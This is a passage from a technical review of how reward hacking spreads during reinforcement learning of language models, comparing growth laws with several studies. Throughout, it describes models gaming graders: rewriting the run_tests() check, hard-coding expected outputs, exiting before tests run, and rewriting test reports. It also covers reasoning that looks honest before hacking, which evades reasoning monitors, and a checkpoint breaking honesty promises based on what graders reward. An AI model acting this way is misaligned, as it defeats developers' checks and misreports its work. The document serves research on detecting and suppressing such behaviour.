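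Of eight models trained with GRPO directly, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including exploits that o4-mini used without being asked, which made up 1.2% of the total. The exploit rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but susceptible models learned the exploit within 100 steps. The rate peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but stayed near zero in Llama3.1-8B despite the same fine-tuning.

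Every law in this family fits a long flat start followed by a steep rise. Distinguishing them requires both the starting share and the ratio of midpoint to rise time, but a starting share of "nearly zero" could mean 0.1% or 0.01%. Under the softmax policy gradient, the expected ratio differs tenfold between those two values. Khalifa and colleagues fitted no formula, and they plotted rolling averages, which stretch a steep rise and make the ratio look smaller than it is.

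At the end of the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the test in 85.0% of cases when it sampled normally and in 96.3% when it always chose the most likely next token. The curves describe a behavior's share of sampled outputs, so only the 85.0% figure is comparable with them.

A second experiment varied the percentage of exploits in the training data. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about three billion parameters on 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three models were slowest to start exploiting when trained on 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with every percentage, so the percentage affected only the timing, as the laws predict for a lasting reward gap. The other two models leveled off lower when trained on 5%, at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45% to 52% for the higher percentages.

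Final exploit rates below 100% are consistent with a reward gap that closed before the exploit took over. In that case, an exploit that starts rarer ends lower. Under the replicator equation, two runs that accumulate the same total gap end as far apart in log-odds as they started. If twice the dose means about twice the starting share, the 10% and 20% versions should have ended at least 0.7 apart in log-odds, but rates between 45% and 52% are at most 0.3 apart. The accumulated gap may have differed between versions, since a model that exploits more gets less practice at the puzzle, or the starting shares may not have been proportional to the dose.

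The attempts to suppress the exploit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct change different terms of the formula. Removing all exploits from the fine-tuning data lowers the starting share, and the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout the run while accuracy reached about 78%. A penalty instead narrows the reward gap. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. At 0.75, honest work earns more only on puzzles that the model solves more than 75% of the time, and at 0.25 this threshold falls to 25%. All the penalties kept the exploit rate below 20%, and larger penalties kept it lower, as expected from the smaller reward gap.

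### Predicting onset from the whole recipe

In some cases, Deng and colleagues saw a model with more initial exploits reach onset (a 50% share) later. The starting share alone therefore does not set the timing, and an engineer could not predict the midpoint just by measuring that share before training. They repeated each recipe several times and measured the starting rates from large samples, so the finding is more reliable than one from a single pair of runs.

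In 305 of their 325 runs, the prompt stated that a function named run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function. The model could then write its own version, and the flawed grader ran that version. In the other 20 runs, the prompt included example tests that the model could hard-code. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 for passing either the real tests or the flawed check.

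The simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a table of behavior shares. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct output, an exploit and anything else, which it estimates by sampling the model before training. It then repeats three operations. It draws outputs for the problems that the recipe schedules at that step. It gives each output a normalized advantage, as GRPO does. Then it shifts the log-ratios of all problems, including those not in the batch:

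push = A · D + b

Here D is the change in a problem's log-ratio since the start of training. A and b both depend on the sampled advantages, through learned numbers that describe how strongly an output on one problem affects each behavior on another. The shift is the learning rate times a running average of the push. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to a few real training runs and can then simulate recipes they have never run.

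The softmax policy gradient with one logit per behavior is a special case of SimHack. Ignoring the running average, it is the case where A is zero and problems affect only themselves. The exploit's log-ratio against "anything else" must then rise in proportion to 2E + C, where E and C are the summed advantages of the sampled exploits and of the correct outputs. SimHack can also represent many other rules because its learned parameters are free, so its success doesn't show that real runs follow the softmax curve. Deng and colleagues compared simulated with real trajectories but fitted no closed-form curve.

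SimHack was fitted to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and then used to predict the onset for eight Qwen3-4B recipes, with 100 simulated runs per recipe. Its median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Predicting the onset of five real runs from five other real runs of the same recipe was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

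The recipe with the lowest learning rate lowers both average errors, because the simulator and the real runs both have an error of exactly zero there. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step to runs that never reach onset, so we would expect zero error if the typical run at that rate, real or simulated, never reached onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

Chance alone makes the median of five real runs differ from the median of five others by about a quarter, even when the model, recipe and problems are identical.

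The objection holds against forecasts that use only the starting share, but the midpoint formulas also include the learning rate and the accumulated gap, which both differ between models and recipes. The difference in speed needed to reverse the expected order depends on the law. Under the replicator equation, a behavior that starts at 0.1% can reach the midpoint before one that starts at 1% if its selection rate is 1.5 times as high. Under the softmax policy gradient, its learning rate times the gap has to be more than nine times as large. If the starting shares differ widely, reversals by modest changes in recipe would therefore count against a pure softmax law.

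When the recipe stays fixed, the starting share predicts the order in which behaviors spread. In Prime Intellect's runs with bonus words, for example, rarer words generally took longer. But an engineer with a new model doesn't know the reward gap in advance, because it depends on how fast honest skill will improve. SimHack gets this information from reference runs. Ten runs of the small model took about 133 GPU-hours, against 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute from about the third recipe onward.

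Its predictions also held up when Deng and colleagues used them to choose the order of training problems. They designed problem orderings, kept the four that looked safest in simulation, and trained the larger model on each. Onset came on average 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. However, problem order also affects the measurement of onset, which depends on the exploit share in the current batch of only 16 problems. In a batch of problems prone to exploits, that share can cross one half before exploiting has spread to other problems.

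The fitted numbers suggest that transfer between problems is a main part of the spread. In the runs with visible example tests, wrong programs that passed the examples by luck were common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet the hard-coded answers took over. Hard-coding is a single method that works on nearly every problem, while wrong programs pass on only some. SimHack's list of the problems most likely to spread exploits included one where the model hard-coded three expected outputs and returned zero for everything else.

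Deng and colleagues use a slightly wider definition of an exploit than the one behind the curves. They include failed attempts, and correct solutions that come with a tampered test. A correct solution earns full reward with or without the tampering, so part of the measured share is behavior with no reward advantage over honest work.

### A takeover without a reward gap

Exploits and correct answers can also earn exactly the same reward. Moya and colleagues analyze this case by dividing outputs into correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers. Let p be the share of outputs that the grader accepts and q the share of hacks among those. They derive a general equation for the log-odds of hacks against correct answers under the policy gradient. With one logit per kind of output, it reduces to

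speed of the log-odds = learning rate · p(1 − p) · (2q − 1)

Hacks gain on correct answers if they are already more common, and lose ground otherwise. Barzdukas et al. and Geodesic proved this for tied behaviors.

In the general equation, the outcome also depends on how the two kinds of answer share parameters. The update that moves a model away from rejected answers may increase hacks more than correct answers, and then hacks can grow from below one half. Moya and colleagues saw this in a small artificial policy with fixed features. Starting from q = 0.3, the hacked share rose along with acceptance, while correctness rose at first and then fell. Starting from q = 0.1, correctness rose throughout the run.

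They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the others, so a model could pass by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five seeds. Afterward, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

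With one logit per kind of output, only chance would move an even split between hacks and correct answers, pushing some runs one way and some the other, as in Geodesic's simulations. A near-total takeover by hacks, averaged over five seeds, therefore means that something favored them. It may be the shared parameters, as the theory allows, or the reward gap may only seem to be zero because of how the researchers labeled the outputs. A model that tries to follow the rules sometimes makes a mistake and gets a rejection, while copying the hint hardly ever fails. If failed attempts counted as honest work, as they do in the coding model, copying would have the higher mean reward, and the replicator equation would predict the takeover too. Labels that describe only the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

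The curve is weak evidence for choosing between the laws. Moya and colleagues plot averages at rounds 0, 5, 10 and 20, starting from 30%, and any of the laws can pass close to four such points. They did not fit any of the laws.

The remedy needs extra information from audits, which reveal whether accepted answers are correct. A correction to the update uses this information to move probability from audited hacks to correct answers without slowing the growth in acceptance. Test accuracy reached 97.2% when all accepted answers were audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. In terms of the curves, the grader provides no reward gap in favor of honest work, so the audits create one.

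### Runs in which no exploit appears

Several attempts to produce an exploit have failed. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without prepared examples never learned the exploit. Wang and colleagues saw no takeoff for blessing phrases in instruction following or for the rigid structure in health questions, and suspect both were too rare at the start. Researchers at EleutherAI, who want to measure very low exploit rates, have also reported failing to elicit exploits.

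Such a failure implies a different starting share under each law. Suppose the coding model trains for 1,000 steps with a constant reward gap of 0.2, and its exploit never takes off. Under the replicator equation, the exploit's starting share must have been below one in 10⁴³, so the model practically never produces it. Under the softmax policy gradient, a starting share just under 0.5% is enough to explain the failure, and for GRPO with very large groups, just under 0.2%. Under the policy gradient, an exploit that appears in one output out of 300 could therefore go unnoticed for the whole run and take over if training continued.

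In Khalifa and colleagues' six models, the reward gap probably shrank as well, because the models were learning to solve the puzzle. A failed attempt by itself is therefore weak evidence of how rare an exploit is. A large sample taken before training would give a better estimate. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems, about a million in total, which is enough to find exploits that occur a few times per million. If the exploit's rate in such a sample and the reward gap are both known, the length of a run without a takeoff limits how fast the exploit could be spreading and can rule out the replicator curve.

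## Forecasts and observations from large training runs

Companies that train large models can track how often a model uses an exploit throughout a run, but they rarely publish the curve. Most public evidence from large runs compares a model at two or three points in training, too few to show a sigmoid. The most detailed exception comes from Reflection AI, which releases open models and uses equations from this family to forecast which behaviors will spread during training.

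### Reflection AI's forecasting method

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a model with about 501 billion parameters. The company first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and then a reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO. The forecasts are for a version of Beam that the company trained for safety, honesty and conversation. It later merged that version's abilities into the final model.

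Before reinforcement learning starts, the team samples groups of outputs from the SFT model, scores them, and measures each behavior's share of the outputs, π, and its selective advantage, g. The selective advantage is the behavior's mean reward minus that of the alternatives, divided by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. A few dozen scored groups are enough to measure both. The method also needs a learning constant, κη, which combines the learning rate with everything else in the recipe that affects how fast a behavior spreads. The team fits this constant on one completed run and reuses it for the others.

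Each batch raises a behavior's log-weight, which plays the part of a logit, by κη times its share times its mean normalized advantage. That advantage is (1 − π)g for the behavior and −πg for everything else, so the log-odds change at

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Behaviors with a positive g spread, those with a negative g shrink, and those with g near zero stay at about their SFT share. A second equation gives the growth of the average reward R:

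dR/dt = κη · σ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within a group. The reward rises as long as outputs in the same group still earn different rewards. It levels off at what Reflection AI calls the pass@k ceiling. Pass@k usually means the fraction of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves.

Across 318 training runs, the gains that the reward equation predicted for each reward component had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the ceiling alone. These correlations account for 62% and 21% of the variation, respectively. With the same constant, the behavior equation also predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The team used such predictions to design filters and reward changes against template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting.

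### Two equations from different laws

Reflection AI's behavior equation is the softmax policy-gradient law, with the reward gap measured in standard deviations, because the speed at which the log-odds rise contains the factor π(1 − π). Reflection AI calls the equation "replicator-type", but under the replicator equation that speed is constant. A rare behavior therefore takes a long time to start spreading, as it does under the softmax law.

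The reward equation matches the replicator equation. If every output's log-weight rises in proportion to its advantage, however rare the output is, the average reward grows at a rate proportional to the variance of the rewards. Dividing the advantages by σ_R, as GRPO does, turns the variance into the standard deviation. Reflection AI presents this equation as the same update applied to the reward, but the equation lacks that update's factor π.

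For a task with pass-or-fail rewards and one kind of success, the softmax law with GRPO's division gives

dR/dt = κη · σ_R · 2R(1 − R)

The next table, calculated from the two formulas, compares them. Speeds are in units of κη and times in units of 1/κη.

| Success rate | Speed, Reflection AI's reward equation | Speed, softmax law with GRPO's division | Time to 50%, reward equation | Time to 50%, softmax law |
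|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.002 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | – | – |

Between success rates of 30% and 70%, the two speeds differ by a nearly constant factor of 2 to 2.4. A fitted constant can absorb that factor, so the reward equation could forecast well on tasks of medium difficulty even if the model followed the softmax law. But the constant would then be about half its true value, and the behavior equation, which reuses it, would predict that every behavior spreads at about half its true speed. If the model instead followed the reward equation, the behavior equation would greatly overestimate how long rare behaviors stay rare.

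The difference also affects how fast an unwanted behavior disappears. Suppose 30% of outputs have an unwanted format, a reward change sets g to −0.3, and κη is 0.5. Under the behavior equation, the format's share falls to 5% in about 71 steps but takes about 349 to reach 1%. With constant log-odds speed, the same declines take 14 and 25 steps. An engineer who checks the run after 100 steps would judge the fix successful in both cases, but under the behavior equation the model would still produce the format often enough for a later reward change to bring it back.

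### The evidence behind the forecasts

This is the developer's account of its internal runs, and no outside group has checked it. The method description does not give the learning constant's value, the number of misbehaviors forecast, or how often a forecast had the wrong direction. Reflection AI compares the reward equation with the pass@k ceiling but not with other growth laws. It also does not say whether the run that supplied the constant is among the 318, or whether the team recorded its forecasts before the runs ended.

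Correlation is a lenient test because it doesn't depend on scale. Doubling every forecast would leave the correlation at 0.79. The 318 runs probably shared data, graders and starting models, so they are not independent tests.

Predicting whether a misbehavior grows or shrinks mainly tests the sign of g, since every law in this family gives the same direction when two behaviors compete. Reflection AI plots forecast curves for misbehaviors, with error bands, next to the observed rates, but it doesn't report a measure of how well the curves fit or compare them with a logistic curve fitted to the same data.

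Another result in the Beam report suggests that one constant per recipe isn't enough. The team rewrote the reasoning in its SFT examples to be more concise and less formulaic. The new starting model scored the same as the old one on an in-house comparison of conversations, but improved much faster under an identical reinforcement-learning recipe. This fits the reward equation if the new model's outputs varied more in reward. Otherwise the constant depends on the starting model, and a value fitted on one run could give wrong predictions for the next.

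The gap g can also change during a run. In Beam's separate training on coding and other agentic tasks, an AI judge examined programs that had passed their tests, and any it flagged as reward hacking earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. The team updated the judge's instructions as the model discovered new hacks. In the coding model, such a judge would make the gap of +0.2 negative if it caught more than a fifth of exploits. A new exploit would still spread with the full gap until the instructions covered it.

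How far an exploit spreads during such a delay depends on the law. With the coding model's usual numbers and a delay of 100 steps, an exploit that starts at 1% reaches only 1.2% under the ordinary softmax policy gradient, but 99.5% under the replicator equation.

### A forecast with error bars

The forecast for a rare behavior can be very uncertain, because a few dozen groups contain few examples of it. Suppose the team scores 40 groups of 16 outputs from the coding model, 640 in all, and finds six exploits. The estimated starting share is 0.94%, with a 95% interval from about 0.34% to 2.04%. If the exploit's gap g is 0.5 standard deviations and κη = 0.5, the midpoints are as follows.

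| Starting share | Midpoint, Reflection AI's behavior equation | Midpoint, replicator equation with the same constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | step 602 | step 23 |
| 0.94% | step 230 | step 19 |
| 2.04% | step 111 | step 15 |

Under the replicator equation, sampling error in the starting share moves the midpoint by about four steps either way. Doubling the share makes the midpoint earlier by 0.69/s, or about three steps here. Under the behavior equation, doubling the share roughly halves the wait, from 230 steps to 120, so the forecast is only as precise as the estimate of the starting share.

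The gap g is even harder to measure than the share π. If rewards vary about equally within both behaviors, the standard error of g is about 1/√(n · π(1 − π)), where n is the number of outputs. For the exploit this is 0.41, almost as large as g, so the sample can't reliably show whether the exploit will spread. Reducing the error to 0.25, half of g, would take about 1,700 outputs. For a format that appears in 30% of the same 640 outputs, the error is only 0.09. The formatting habits that Reflection AI suppressed may have been common enough to measure with a few dozen groups, but the same sample would give little information about a rare exploit.

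If a sample of 640 outputs contains no exploits, the starting share is below about 0.47% with 95% confidence. If g is 0.5, the behavior equation then puts the midpoint no earlier than about step 450, while the replicator equation puts it after step 21. A clean sample before training is therefore much more reassuring if the behavior equation holds.

These intervals treat the outputs as independent. Exploits tend to cluster on certain prompts, so 40 prompts give less information than 640 separate prompts would. Run-to-run variation, which Deng and colleagues measured, adds error.

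### What supervised fine-tuning settles in advance

Some companies have found that SFT already determines most of a model's safety behavior, which seems to leave little for reinforcement learning to change. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only pretraining and SFT. The two sets of versions behaved much alike on tests of refusals, alignment dilemmas and user conversations. One test measured how often the model cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit. The interpretability team behind the study warns against extending the finding to other model families or to future Gemini models. A commenter suggested that the result may only show that Google's safety reinforcement learning has little effect. Reflection AI also cites a post by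 F. Cairns, *SFT Also Drives Safety Eval Results in Olmo 3* (2026), as evidence for the same pattern.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) also finds small changes. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers shifted alignment measures by 1.53 percentage points on average, less than SFT did. But a shift of that size can be large for a rare behavior. In log-odds, a rise from 0.1% to 1.6% covers about 40% of the distance from 0.1% to 50%.

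Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) show in *Steering RL Training* that a behavior's starting share can be a poor predictor of how far it will spread. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with the `run_tests()` loophole that SimHack's main experiments also used. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of answers. They then trained it for 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 outputs per prompt and 256 per batch. Exploits overtook correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 79% of test answers, and another 14% were correct but also tried to replace the grader's function.

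If the share in such a run starts at 0.09% and reaches 50% at step 90, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 56 steps under the replicator equation, 14 under the square-root law of large-group GRPO, and about 2 under the softmax policy gradient. Wong and colleagues released the environment, so others could measure the rise time on repeated runs with enough samples. A rise that took dozens of steps would rule out the pure softmax law for this setup, provided the gap and the learning rate stayed roughly constant.

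Wong and colleagues also compared removing the exploit's reward advantage with penalizing the exploit. Discarding every detected exploit before the update removed its direct advantage, but the exploit rate still rose to 0.9%. They attribute this to correct answers that also tampered with the tests, which the filter kept and training continued to reward. A penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer held the rate at about 0%. Reflection AI used both filters and reward changes, and this result suggests that the reward changes should be more reliable.

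Reflection AI's behavior equation can reconcile these findings. Training barely changes how often a behavior appears if it earns about the same reward as its alternatives, which may describe much of what Gemini's safety tests measure. A behavior with a large reward advantage can go from almost never appearing to almost always appearing. If two behaviors earn the same reward and a third earns less, the more common of the tied pair gains on the other under the softmax law. Geodesic has proposed testing this directly by giving models a harmless trait in SFT, such as calling software bugs "goblins", varying how often it appears, and measuring how much of it survives reinforcement learning.

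Developers can also use SFT to raise a behavior's starting share. Beam rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so Reflection AI first trained it on examples in which two thirds of the answers were abstentions. This gave reinforcement learning abstentions to reward. Safety training can lower the starting share of harmful behavior. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that safety training protects a model by making harmful outputs too rare for RL to sample and reinforce. The paper compares base and instruction-tuned models and attributes the protection to safety training, not model size.

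In other studies of open models, a behavior's share after SFT was by itself a poor forecast of how it would change. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, whose developers published checkpoints after SFT, after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning. Habits learned in SFT sometimes grew and sometimes shrank later, and the researchers found no simple rule to predict which. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that how often the model remarks that it is being tested increased in SFT, decreased in preference training, and increased again in reinforcement learning. Neither result refutes the behavior equation, which requires the selective advantage at each stage as well as the share.

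Researchers have tried to forecast the changes from preference training using the data alone. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* predicted shifts in an Olmo model's values with a rank correlation of 0.741, but most of the change came from the model refusing less often, so the method may have detected only that tendency. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes a similar forecasting method from the company Goodfire. Both methods use training data instead of sampled rewards, and neither gives a curve over time.

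*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) shows a change during reinforcement learning by comparing an early and a late checkpoint from the run that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then worked on coding tasks after promising to be honest.

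The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of cases after learning from documents that the grader rewards completion, close to its rate before the documents, and in 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its previous rate. The researchers see some evidence that the late model's honesty depends on what it believes graders reward, and that this developed during the run. Two checkpoints are too few to show whether the change followed a sigmoid, and the reward gap for this tendency is unknown.

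### Exploits in Anthropic's production environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in real training environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about possible hacks, through either its prompt or synthetic training documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on vulnerable coding tasks. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Anthropic has not released the model or the details of its training setup, so outsiders cannot remeasure the starting shares or reward gaps in those runs.

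In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on difficult programming problems. Each model could pass the tests by ending the program before they ran, making every comparison return "equal", or rewriting the test report. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the right answer format.

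| Setting | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes the hacks and asks the model not to use them | Learned to hack with most penalty strengths | Learned to hack with most penalty strengths |
| About 70,000 synthetic documents describe the hacks, no hint in the prompt | Both models learned, with two seeds each | Neither model learned |
| Both documents and prompt | Both models learned | Both models learned |

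The pattern fits a difference in the hacks' starting share. The documents taught the models about the hacks but mostly didn't make hacking more likely, while a description in the prompt probably did. Golechha and colleagues also widened the reward gap by choosing problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, solved only about 5% of the time. For the document runs, they enlarged the groups and raised the upper clipping limit, both of which help a rare behavior spread. Since they changed several things at once, we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed.

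The experiments in the prompted setting also included a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Even the strongest penalty didn't reliably prevent hacking. With that penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then hacked anyway, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would underestimate the exploit's share.

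One of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo runs learned to hack and later stopped. This can't happen under a law with a constant positive reward gap. Either the gap changed sign, for example because honest skill improved or the hack began to fail, or the noise in a network with shared parameters was large enough to reverse a takeover. A high exploit rate at one checkpoint of a large run may therefore not be final.

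### From 2% to one half

If an alarm goes off when exploits pass 2% of outputs, the time left before they reach one half depends on the learning rule but not on the starting share. It is 3.9/s under the replicator equation and 28.4/(ηΔ) under the ordinary softmax policy gradient. For the coding model, these times are 39 steps and 284 steps.

The engineer usually doesn't know s or Δ, but can measure how long the share takes to double from 2% to 4%. The table gives the time left after a doubling that took 20 steps.

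| Law | From 2% to 50% | From 2% to 4% | Steps from 4% to 50%, if the doubling took 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 3.9/s | 0.71/s | 89 |
| GRPO, very large groups, only the exploit passes | 6.9/η | 2.2/η | 43 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 28.4/(ηΔ) | 13.2/(ηΔ) | 23 |

Under the softmax law, the behavior takes the longest to spread overall, but an engineer who has measured one doubling has the least time left to react, because each further doubling takes about half as long as the one before. An engineer who measured a doubling time of 20 steps and assumed exponential growth would expect several more doublings of 20 steps each and would react too late.

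A small batch can set off the alarm too early. With 256 outputs per step, the measured share passes 2% when at least six outputs are exploits. At a true share of 1%, this happens by chance in about one batch in twenty. Under the softmax law, the coding model's exploit takes 257 steps to grow from 1% to 2%, so the alarm would almost certainly go off long before the true share reached 2%. An engineer who started timing the next doubling when the alarm went off would overestimate how long it takes, and therefore the time left.
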